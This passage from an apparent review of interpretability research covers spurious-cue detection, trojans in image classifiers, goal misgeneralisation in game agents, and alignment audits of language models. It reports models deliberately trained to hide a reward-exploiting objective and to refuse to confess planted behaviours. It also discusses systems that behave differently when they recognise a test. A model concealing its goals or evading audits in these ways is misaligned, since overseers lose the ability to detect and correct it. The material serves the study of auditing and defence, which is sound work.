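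Editing the highlighted area and watching the output adds evidence that the area affects the decision, a stronger claim that doesn't depend on how the map was drawn. But editing the suppressor $x_2$ would also change the output, and so would editing the watermark in a network trained without watermarks. To call the model a Clever Hans predictor, a developer also has to show that the cue correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task, and that the model uses the cue in the direction of that correlation. Pasting in the tag and comparing tagged with untagged photographs showed that the horse classifier meets these conditions.

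In the watermark study, the fall from 0.92 to 0.79 showed that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. This test needs no attribution map, but it requires someone who already suspects the watermark and can collect photographs in which it is no longer associated with dogs.

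## Can attribution reveal a fault nobody is looking for?

Clark and colleagues had added the watermark to the photographs, so they knew where to measure. An auditor, or a developer who inherits a finished model, doesn't have that advantage. Attribution has sometimes exposed a fault that nobody suspected, such as the padding around the aeroplanes. But researchers publish the faults they find, so we can't use those cases to estimate how many they missed. To do that, somebody has to plant a fault, hide it from the people searching, and count how often they find it.

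### Huskies, wolves and snow

LIME is an attribution method that needs only black-box access. It hides random parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each part's score is its weight in the linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested whether it helps people notice a bad classifier.

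Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 hand-picked photographs. Every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

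The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

The test had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and 12 students had already named the snow without explanations. The test included no sound classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have made students distrust a good one too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

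In a larger user study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. The study included a control for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention. Uninformative explanations made participants' predictions worse, so attention alone probably doesn't account for the benefit of good explanations. But predicting a classifier's decisions is a different task from finding its faults.

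Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to the problem of an unknown fault. They trained two classifiers to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from posts full of giveaways, such as author names and header information, and the second from data with many of these removed. The first scored higher on test posts from the same collection, 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on web pages about the two subjects, 57.3% against 69.0%.

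Crowd workers without expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations for a few posts and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. They usually chose correctly, although test accuracy favored the wrong classifier. However, they could compare two models, which someone with only one model cannot do.

### When nobody mentions the artefact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the test harder. Adebayo had also led the 2018 sanity checks. The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate age group), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they added an artefact to one category only, either a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

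To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other categories. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's category, and as clean only if fewer than 10% switched with each of the three artefacts. Lapuschkin and colleagues had done a similar test on a smaller scale when they pasted the source tag onto a picture of a car.

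The researchers compared three families of explanation:

- Attribution: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.
- Concept activation: the user collects examples of a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", and the software estimates how strongly a category's score reacts to it. They used a method called TCAV.
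- Influential training examples: the software ranks the training images by how much each one affected the network's error on a given test image.

For attribution, they compared maps using the structural similarity index. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. An "ideal" map gives relevance only to the artefact. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

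| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: flawed network's map and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: clean network's map and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: flawed and clean networks, images with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: flawed and clean networks, images without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
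| Blur: flawed network's map and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: flawed and clean networks, blurred images | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Blur: flawed and clean networks, ordinary images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When the image contained a tag, the flawed network's map highlighted it, but the clean network's map often did too, which is a false alarm. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean networks were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of flawed networks (0.76 against 0.71). The watermark study of 2026 later found the same false alarms in networks trained without watermarks. Even when a network depended on the blur, its maps hardly resembled the ideal map.

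Images without the artefact represent a developer who doesn't know what to look for, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert that developer. The numbers for the tag support this less clearly than the text suggests. The flawed and clean networks' maps were only weakly similar, except with guided backpropagation. But the tables don't show how similar the maps of two separately trained clean networks are, so a similarity of 0.37 could reflect the flaw or ordinary variation between networks.

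Concept activation revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did not reveal reliance on the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than attribution. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the flawed and clean networks looked alike. They also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

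When given a tagged test image, the method that finds influential training examples returned more tagged training images if the network was flawed. But to notice this, a developer has to choose a tagged image and see what the results have in common. One common quality measure for this method is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the correct category. This share improved for flawed networks, so it could give a developer more confidence in a worse model.

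The researchers then gave explanations of dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
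|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only concept activation led people to reject the flawed model, and only when they had been warned that there might be an artefact. SmoothGrad had some effect, since unwarned participants gave the flawed model a 3 and the clean model a 4. That difference might be useful to a company that investigates every lukewarm rating. But SmoothGrad's ratings were the same with and without the warning, so the warning did not help people recognise the artefact on the maps.

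### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. To show this, they constructed perfect maps for an imaginary pair of flawed and clean models, then replaced them with random noise. On the measure that compares a flawed model's map with the ideal map, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values near zero for random images. The small constant in the similarity formula may explain the difference, because it dominates the result when the values in both maps are small.

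Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier, called the detector here. It receives an explanation and has to say whether the model behind it is flawed or clean. The idea comes from information theory. If the detector is as good as possible, its average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, is approximately

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}$$

Here $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed models and those of clean models. It is 0 if the two sets follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The detectors were seldom good enough for the approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy as the score instead. Guessing would score 0.5. On the constructed example, the perfect maps scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

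The real tests used two collections of simple artificial shapes, with a square, a stripe or noise as the artefact. For each artefact, 100 flawed and 100 clean networks were trained. The detector learned from 70 of each kind and was tested on the other 30. With maps from Integrated Gradients, it scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. It scored between 0.68 and 0.89 with influential examples, and between 0.57 and 0.74 with concepts.

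On the second collection, the detector was almost perfect even on images from unrelated categories that did not contain the artefact. A person would see nothing unusual in the attribution maps for those images. Training on the artefact had therefore left a trace throughout the network that was present in the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues measured whether the maps look different and whether people draw the right conclusion from them, whereas Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a detector trained on many labelled examples could use the maps to identify flawed networks. The title of Cardozo and colleagues' paper refers to unknown spurious correlations, but the detector was trained on 70 flawed networks with the same artefact it later had to detect. A developer who could build that training set would already know the fault. The detector also only labels a network "flawed" or "clean", which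 doesn't tell the developer what to fix. A harder test would be to train it on some artefacts and try it on others.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, make a similarly optimistic claim about sound. They added coughs to every "happy" clip in an emotional speech dataset and trained a model on it. A LIME-like method that silences short stretches of the recording located the coughs with an AUROC of 0.92. They write that such explanations "would effectively expose the problem" to a developer who didn't know about it. But they knew where the coughs were when they calculated that score. In their printed example, the model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a developer would still have to decide which of the two explanations indicates a fault.

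### Searching without naming the cue

SpRAy is better suited to unknown faults than concept activation because the user does not have to name a cue in advance. Besides the black bar on the tissue slides, Delzer and Bender found another cue they had not planned. In the photographs labelled by hair colour, the background seemed to correlate with the label. They did not test this, and they warn that the plots can mislead when nobody knows how many strategies to expect.

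*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, begins with the training data instead of the model. It looks for attributes $a$ that change the probability of a label $y$,

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

and then tests whether the trained model actually relies on them. This sequence avoids the problem of reading too much into a map, because a cue can be present in the data without the model using it. But the condition also holds for legitimate evidence, such as the word "excellent" in a positive review. Somebody who knows the subject still has to decide which of the attributes are spurious.

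### Planted triggers

Searching the data cannot reveal a trigger that is absent from the data. Trojans, another name for backdoors, may have such triggers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier trained on ImageNet and tested which tools could help people rediscover them. There were four of each type:

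- Patch trojans respond to a small picture inserted into the photograph. A smiley made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- Style trojans respond to the texture of the whole photograph. An image redrawn in the style of a jaguar's coat became a "vizsla", a breed of dog, in 98.1% of cases.
- Natural-feature trojans respond to an ordinary object in the scene. A fork made the classifier answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

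The researchers planted the patches by altering and relabelling one in every 3,000 training images. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily overlook.

They tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, on images that already contained the patch. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's true location, and used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, beat the edge detector consistently. Five others, including LIME and the gradient but not LRP or Integrated Gradients, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

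This measure may be too strict because it counts the whole patch as relevant even if the network uses only part of it. When Bolaños and colleagues, working with drum sounds, counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit as relevant, their best method's score rose to nearly 1, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same. If that also holds for images, the edge detector would still beat most attribution methods.

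The other tools in the study use feature synthesis. They construct an image that makes the network give a chosen answer, so they don't need an existing image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools, two of them new, on 1,000 people. Each group of 100 saw the images from one tool, or from all nine together, and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best result was 49%. No tool reliably helped people find the style trojans, and a tool designed specifically to recover trojans was among the worst. To see if software could replace the human judges, they gave the same questions to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but people did better.

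Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also note that 12 trojans and one multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for dismissing a tool.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest in which one challenge was to beat the 49%. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved image generator, but the style trojans remained unsolved.

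In the other challenge, entrants had to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, a researcher at Oxford, found all four. Two other entries found three each, and the fifth found one.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, starts with a list of words supplied by a language model. It estimates how strongly the classifier reacts to the concept each word names, then does the same for a clean classifier, one without trojans. Concepts that affect only the first classifier are suspicious. Yun's team also compared the classifier with a clean one. These were the two entries that found every secret trigger, and both used a clean classifier for comparison, which the students in the husky test didn't have. None of the five entries relied on relevance maps.

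These results are from 2023 and 2024 and concern image classifiers of a type already several years old. Casper and colleagues proposed similar tests for language models, and the same conference held a separate competition for finding trojans in language models.

### How close are these tests to an auditing game?

In an auditing game, auditors examine a model in which others have deliberately planted a flaw. The trojan tests have the same advantage, since the organisers know the right answer and can mark the auditors' work. The tests in this section differ in how much they gave away:

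| Test | What the searchers knew | What they had to produce | Clean models included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | Nothing about the snow | Their own description | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, unwarned users | Nothing about the artefact | A rating from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Labelled examples of the same fault | "Flawed" or "clean" | Yes |
| Trojan survey | Eight possible triggers | A choice of one | No |
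| Secret trojans | The affected category | Their own guess | No |

The secret trojans come closest to an auditing game, because the entrants could use any method and had no list of options. But the organisers had told them, for example, that something made the classifier answer "lawn mower". Without that information, they would have had to search all 1,000 categories. The game also had no clean models, so it cannot show how often auditors report a fault that isn't there. Such false reports were the main weakness of attribution in the experiments with hospital tags.

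The resemblance to auditing games is not entirely a coincidence. The 2023 trojan paper cites Evan Hubinger's *Automating auditing*, a 2021 proposal on the Alignment Forum, for suggesting difficult debugging tasks for interpretability tools. Still, a trojan links a feature of the input to one wrong label, so an entrant who answers "fork" has found the whole fault. A hidden objective may have no single trigger, and an auditor has to infer it from behaviour across many inputs.

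## When does a wrong cue become a wrong goal?

The horse classifier scored one photograph at a time, and its scores did not affect later photographs. A system that acts step by step, such as a program playing a game, can also fail by pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, even while it still moves and plans well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and study it mostly in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that the Atari agents had received.

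### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. It trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, too varied for it to succeed by memorising a few routes. In all of them, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

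When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end had required the same moves, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The pinball agent's reward was faulty, whereas the CoinRun agent had a sound reward and scored badly on it once the coin moved.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the raw success rate is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues similarly counted how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

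When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner. The agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese varied over quite a large region around it during training.

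*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per level, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops when the agent is within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent. In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ the largest shortfall at which training can stop. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

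Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin then sees many levels with the coin in an unusual place. In their experiments this made agents more robust, though some still learned the wrong goal. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, which is harder to guarantee outside a game.

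### What attribution revealed about a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already applied attribution to a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). The agent's network output a probability for each action (the policy) and an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level, discounted for time (the value function). The researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain the value function, scoring the activations of a middle layer instead of pixels. They grouped the scores into a few features and looked up the game images in which each feature was most active. Some features responded to coins, others to enemies or to buzzsaws, which the agent has to dodge. A user could replay a game and see which objects raised or lowered the value estimate.

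The agent failed about one level in 200, and the replays usually showed why. In one case it drifted too far to the right in mid-air because an enemy had briefly hidden a buzzsaw, and the network, which received only the current image, had no memory of it. Attribution also explained sudden jumps in the estimate. It once rose from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and another time fell from 94% to 85% when it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

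To check that they had identified the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. They removed the direction that represented buzzsaws from the signal passed to the next layer, much as P-ClArC removes a cue. In a second copy they did the same for enemies moving left. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
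|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the kind of failure it was meant to cause. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round. But the edited agent was not completely blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit one in 32.20% of levels, more often than the edited agent did, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

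Attribution had therefore found features that the agent used, but it did not reveal the agent's goal. Coins usually raised the value estimate, as expected of an agent that seeks coins. But when other researchers later tested this same agent with the coin moved, it too ran to the end of the level.

A toy example in *Understanding RL Vision* helps explain the mismatch. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the network's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, the estimates would be the same in every training level and the coin would have a positive score. Finding out what the agent does without one of them requires a level that separates the coin from the wall.

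Langosco and colleagues created such situations for their own agent. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the value function highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers noted that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy favoured moving right while the value function favoured being at the wall, so explaining only the value function would have given the wrong account of the agent's behaviour.

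In Pong, to take another example, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, point out that attribution maps for trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. But when they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Human players did about as well as before (−13.7 and −12.2), and agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so the change had not made the game too hard.

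### How a goal differs from a cue

A person can point to a cue in the input, such as the horse classifier's source tag, but a goal isn't visible in any single input. When the coin is at the end of a level, the agent's behaviour looks the same whether it is trying to reach the coin or the end, so an investigator has to compare its behaviour across many levels.

There may not even be an irrelevant object to remove. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen. The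 keys are a legitimate part of the task, and the fault is in how the agent values them.

A goal can also produce many different behaviours. The tag only raised the "horse" score, while the single objective that Anthropic planted in its chatbot affected many unrelated kinds of answer. Attribution maps of those answers might each highlight different words, and none of the maps would necessarily show the common cause.

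Finally, a system with a goal may be disposed to conceal it, as Anthropic's chatbot was. The horse classifier and the CoinRun agent concealed nothing, and the agent ran past the coin openly. A system can therefore have a goal without concealing it, but concealment makes the goal much harder to find.

### Is a hidden objective just a larger Clever Hans strategy?

There is a good case that a wrong goal is the same kind of failure as a wrong cue. Both arise when the training data fits two explanations and the system learns the unintended one. An ordinary test misses both because its examples share the coincidence in the training data, and counterexamples help against both. Delfosse and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as the name for shortcut learning in reinforcement learning, and a survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), counts Clever Hans behaviour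 as the use of a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already described intentions as well as cues when they discussed whether their Atari agents were cheating. They wrote that the relevance maps made it evident that the Breakout agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel".

On this view, a chatbot that pursues high scores does on a larger scale what Hans did. It responds to what the reward model scores highly instead of what the user needs, as Hans responded to the questioner's posture instead of the sum. "Goal" would then be a convenient word for a large collection of such responses.

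Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal, because the answer depends on how the investigator models the system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The CoinRun agent's goal is similarly ambiguous, because "move right" and "reach the end" describe nearly all of its behaviour equally well.

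Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralisation resembles shortcut learning, but argue that the shortcut is in the reward function the agent appears to pursue, not just in its policy. This matters in new situations, where a classifier that has lost its cue makes mistakes but an agent with the wrong goal continues to act competently. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous because such an agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

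The possibility of concealment strengthens the argument that a wrong goal differs in kind from a wrong cue. Pasting a tag into a picture is an informative test of a classifier because the classifier has no goal that the result could threaten. If a system pursues a goal that discovery would threaten, and can recognise a test, its behaviour in the test may not show what it does elsewhere. Researchers have also shown that whoever trains a model can manipulate its explanations, so the concealment need not come from the system itself.

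The CoinRun experiments support only part of this argument. They show agents competently pursuing the wrong goal but not concealing it, and "move right" is a very simple goal. The Pong agents are harder to classify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a Pong agent as using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. That agent seems to use a wrong cue to pursue the right goal, although Delfosse and colleagues discuss the same behaviour as goal misgeneralisation.

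### What observation would separate them?

Investigators could block the usual route and see whether the system finds another way to the same result. In CoinRun, they could build a level where the path to the end first leads left. An agent that had only learned to move right would get stuck, while one that pursued the end of the level would go left.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of this comparison. Let $\tau$ be the path that the system takes. They calculate how probable the path is for an agent that pursues some reward $R$, and for a "device" $d$ that follows fixed responses:

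$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new situation and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, paths that led to the target's old location got a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

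However, the researchers generated these paths from simple rules, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on what counts as a device. Theirs reacted only to the square in front of it, but a table listing the right move for every square would produce the same path to the old location. The opposite problem is that a goal can be invented to make any behaviour ideal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, deals with this by allowing only goals about the state of the world, not about the system's own actions.

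With white-box access, investigators can also change what the system represents as its target. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a maze agent trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. In one layer, 11 of the 128 groups of activations tracked the cheese. When the researchers raised a single activation, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the actual cheese. It still had to find its way there, so the edit had changed its destination and not just one move. The researchers had only partial control, and some destinations were hard to get the agent to reach.

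Mini and colleagues also examined the same agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese was from the decision point, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent apparently had at least two goals, and a cue, the sight of nearby cheese, helped determine which one it pursued.

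For a language model, the corresponding test is to give it new information about what its graders reward. A model that has only learned separate habits should behave as before, but a model that pursues high scores should start to exploit the information without further training. Anthropic's chatbot did something similar when it exploited errors it had not been directly trained to exploit.

Investigators could test for concealment by comparing how the model behaves when it has reason to think somebody is examining it with how it behaves when it doesn't. A difference would not by itself establish concealment, because signs of an examination can also act as a cue. Hans, for example, answered differently when he could not see the questioner, though he was not hiding anything.

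## How are language models audited for hidden objectives?

The chatbot that added chocolate to a sushi recipe was a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods on it. Anthropic built it for an auditing game and published the results in March 2025. Later work on alignment audits has reused the chatbot and many of the techniques the auditors tried on it.

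### Planting one objective

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial chatbots. They trained it on documents, written by a language model, that presented the 52 invented errors as facts, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting chatbot readily admitted that it was pursuing high scores, which would have made the audit very easy. The researchers stopped this partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, so that concealing its objective became a way to score higher.

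The evidence for a single objective comes from the other 5 errors. The chatbot had only read about these, but it exploited them too. Anthropic argues that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the chatbot's knowledge that they all earn high scores, so this knowledge must explain the 5 new ones. The researchers also introduced further errors at test time, the test suggested above for telling a goal from a set of habits. They report that the chatbot had a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

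Later experiments showed that training a model on documents about a behaviour can by itself make the model behave that way. But those documents described the model's own behaviour, whereas Anthropic's described what graders reward. To add chocolate because graders like it, the chatbot also needed a tendency to seek high grades.

### Four teams of auditors

One group of researchers trained the chatbot and kept the details secret. They gave four teams of auditors varying access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data, and one team got none of the data.

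At first the auditors knew only that something was wrong with the chatbot. After a period of open investigation, the organisers gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the chatbot did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the chatbot exploited errors in reward models and list those errors. Reporting only a symptom, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

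The teams used three main techniques:

- **Behavioural probing** means talking to the model and recording what it does. The auditors catalogued its odd answers, of which there were many, and asked it to rate its own character. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also tried prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue. When the answer began like private notes about what not to mention, the chatbot sometimes wrote that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.
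- **Searching the training data** means looking for documents that could have taught the model its behaviour. Semantic search helps with this by ranking documents according to how close their meaning is to a query, even if they use different words.
- **Reading features** requires white-box access. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks the model's internal activations into many features, few of them active at once. To work out what a feature represents, the auditor looks at the texts that activate it most.

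Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed. Each successful team found the small set of documents about reward models, and could then read the errors there or ask the chatbot to list them. The chatbot's answers would describe the errors as general knowledge but would not acknowledge that it exploited them. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams in one experiment, and notes that a real model may not come with a few documents that fully explain what is wrong with it.

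In a separate study of auditing techniques, the researchers had the chatbot write both sides of a conversation. It had learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but its training had not covered the user's part. When writing as the user, it sometimes wrote a question that exposed the objective.

### Checking the success of the sparse autoencoder

One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the chatbot sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that became active. One feature responded to training documents about the errors of reward models. The auditors seemed to have extracted information that the chatbot had learned but would not disclose.

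Anthropic then considered whether the feature might only reflect a similarity in topic, since the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways. To check, the researchers used the same sentence in a semantic search of the training data, without the chatbot, and found the documents just as well. The edge detector played the same role in the tests of relevance maps, as a comparison that doesn't use the model.

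The researchers then tried a case where the wording doesn't help. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes, because nothing in the recipe resembles a document about reward models. But while the chatbot was writing the recipe, its active features included, alongside those about cooking, some about the errors of reward models. By switching these features off and on, the researchers confirmed that the features caused the chocolate to appear. Like cutting out the source tag and pasting it in, this is an intervention, but it edits the model's internals instead of its input.

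The people who demonstrated the chocolate case already knew the answer. Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, makes audits more successful in practice.

### Auditors that can play more than once

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 another team at Anthropic replaced the human auditors with agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. Researchers can restart an agent from scratch any number of times, with and without a particular tool, and compare how often it succeeds.

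Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. It solved the March 2025 game in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck with its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability. Another agent, built to hold many probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

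Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a public tool, released that October, for auditing models through simulated conversations. The user writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a situation to test, and an auditing model develops it into a conversation. In tests of 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, Petri elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour.

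### AuditBench

A single chatbot is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model responds to Anthropic researchers only with praise but treats everyone else normally.

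Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the assistant had displayed it. They then trained the models not to confess, with two methods. The first taught a model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The second, called KTO, also penalised answers that confessed. Before this stage, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

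The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. It then submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
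|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | Has the model continue plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
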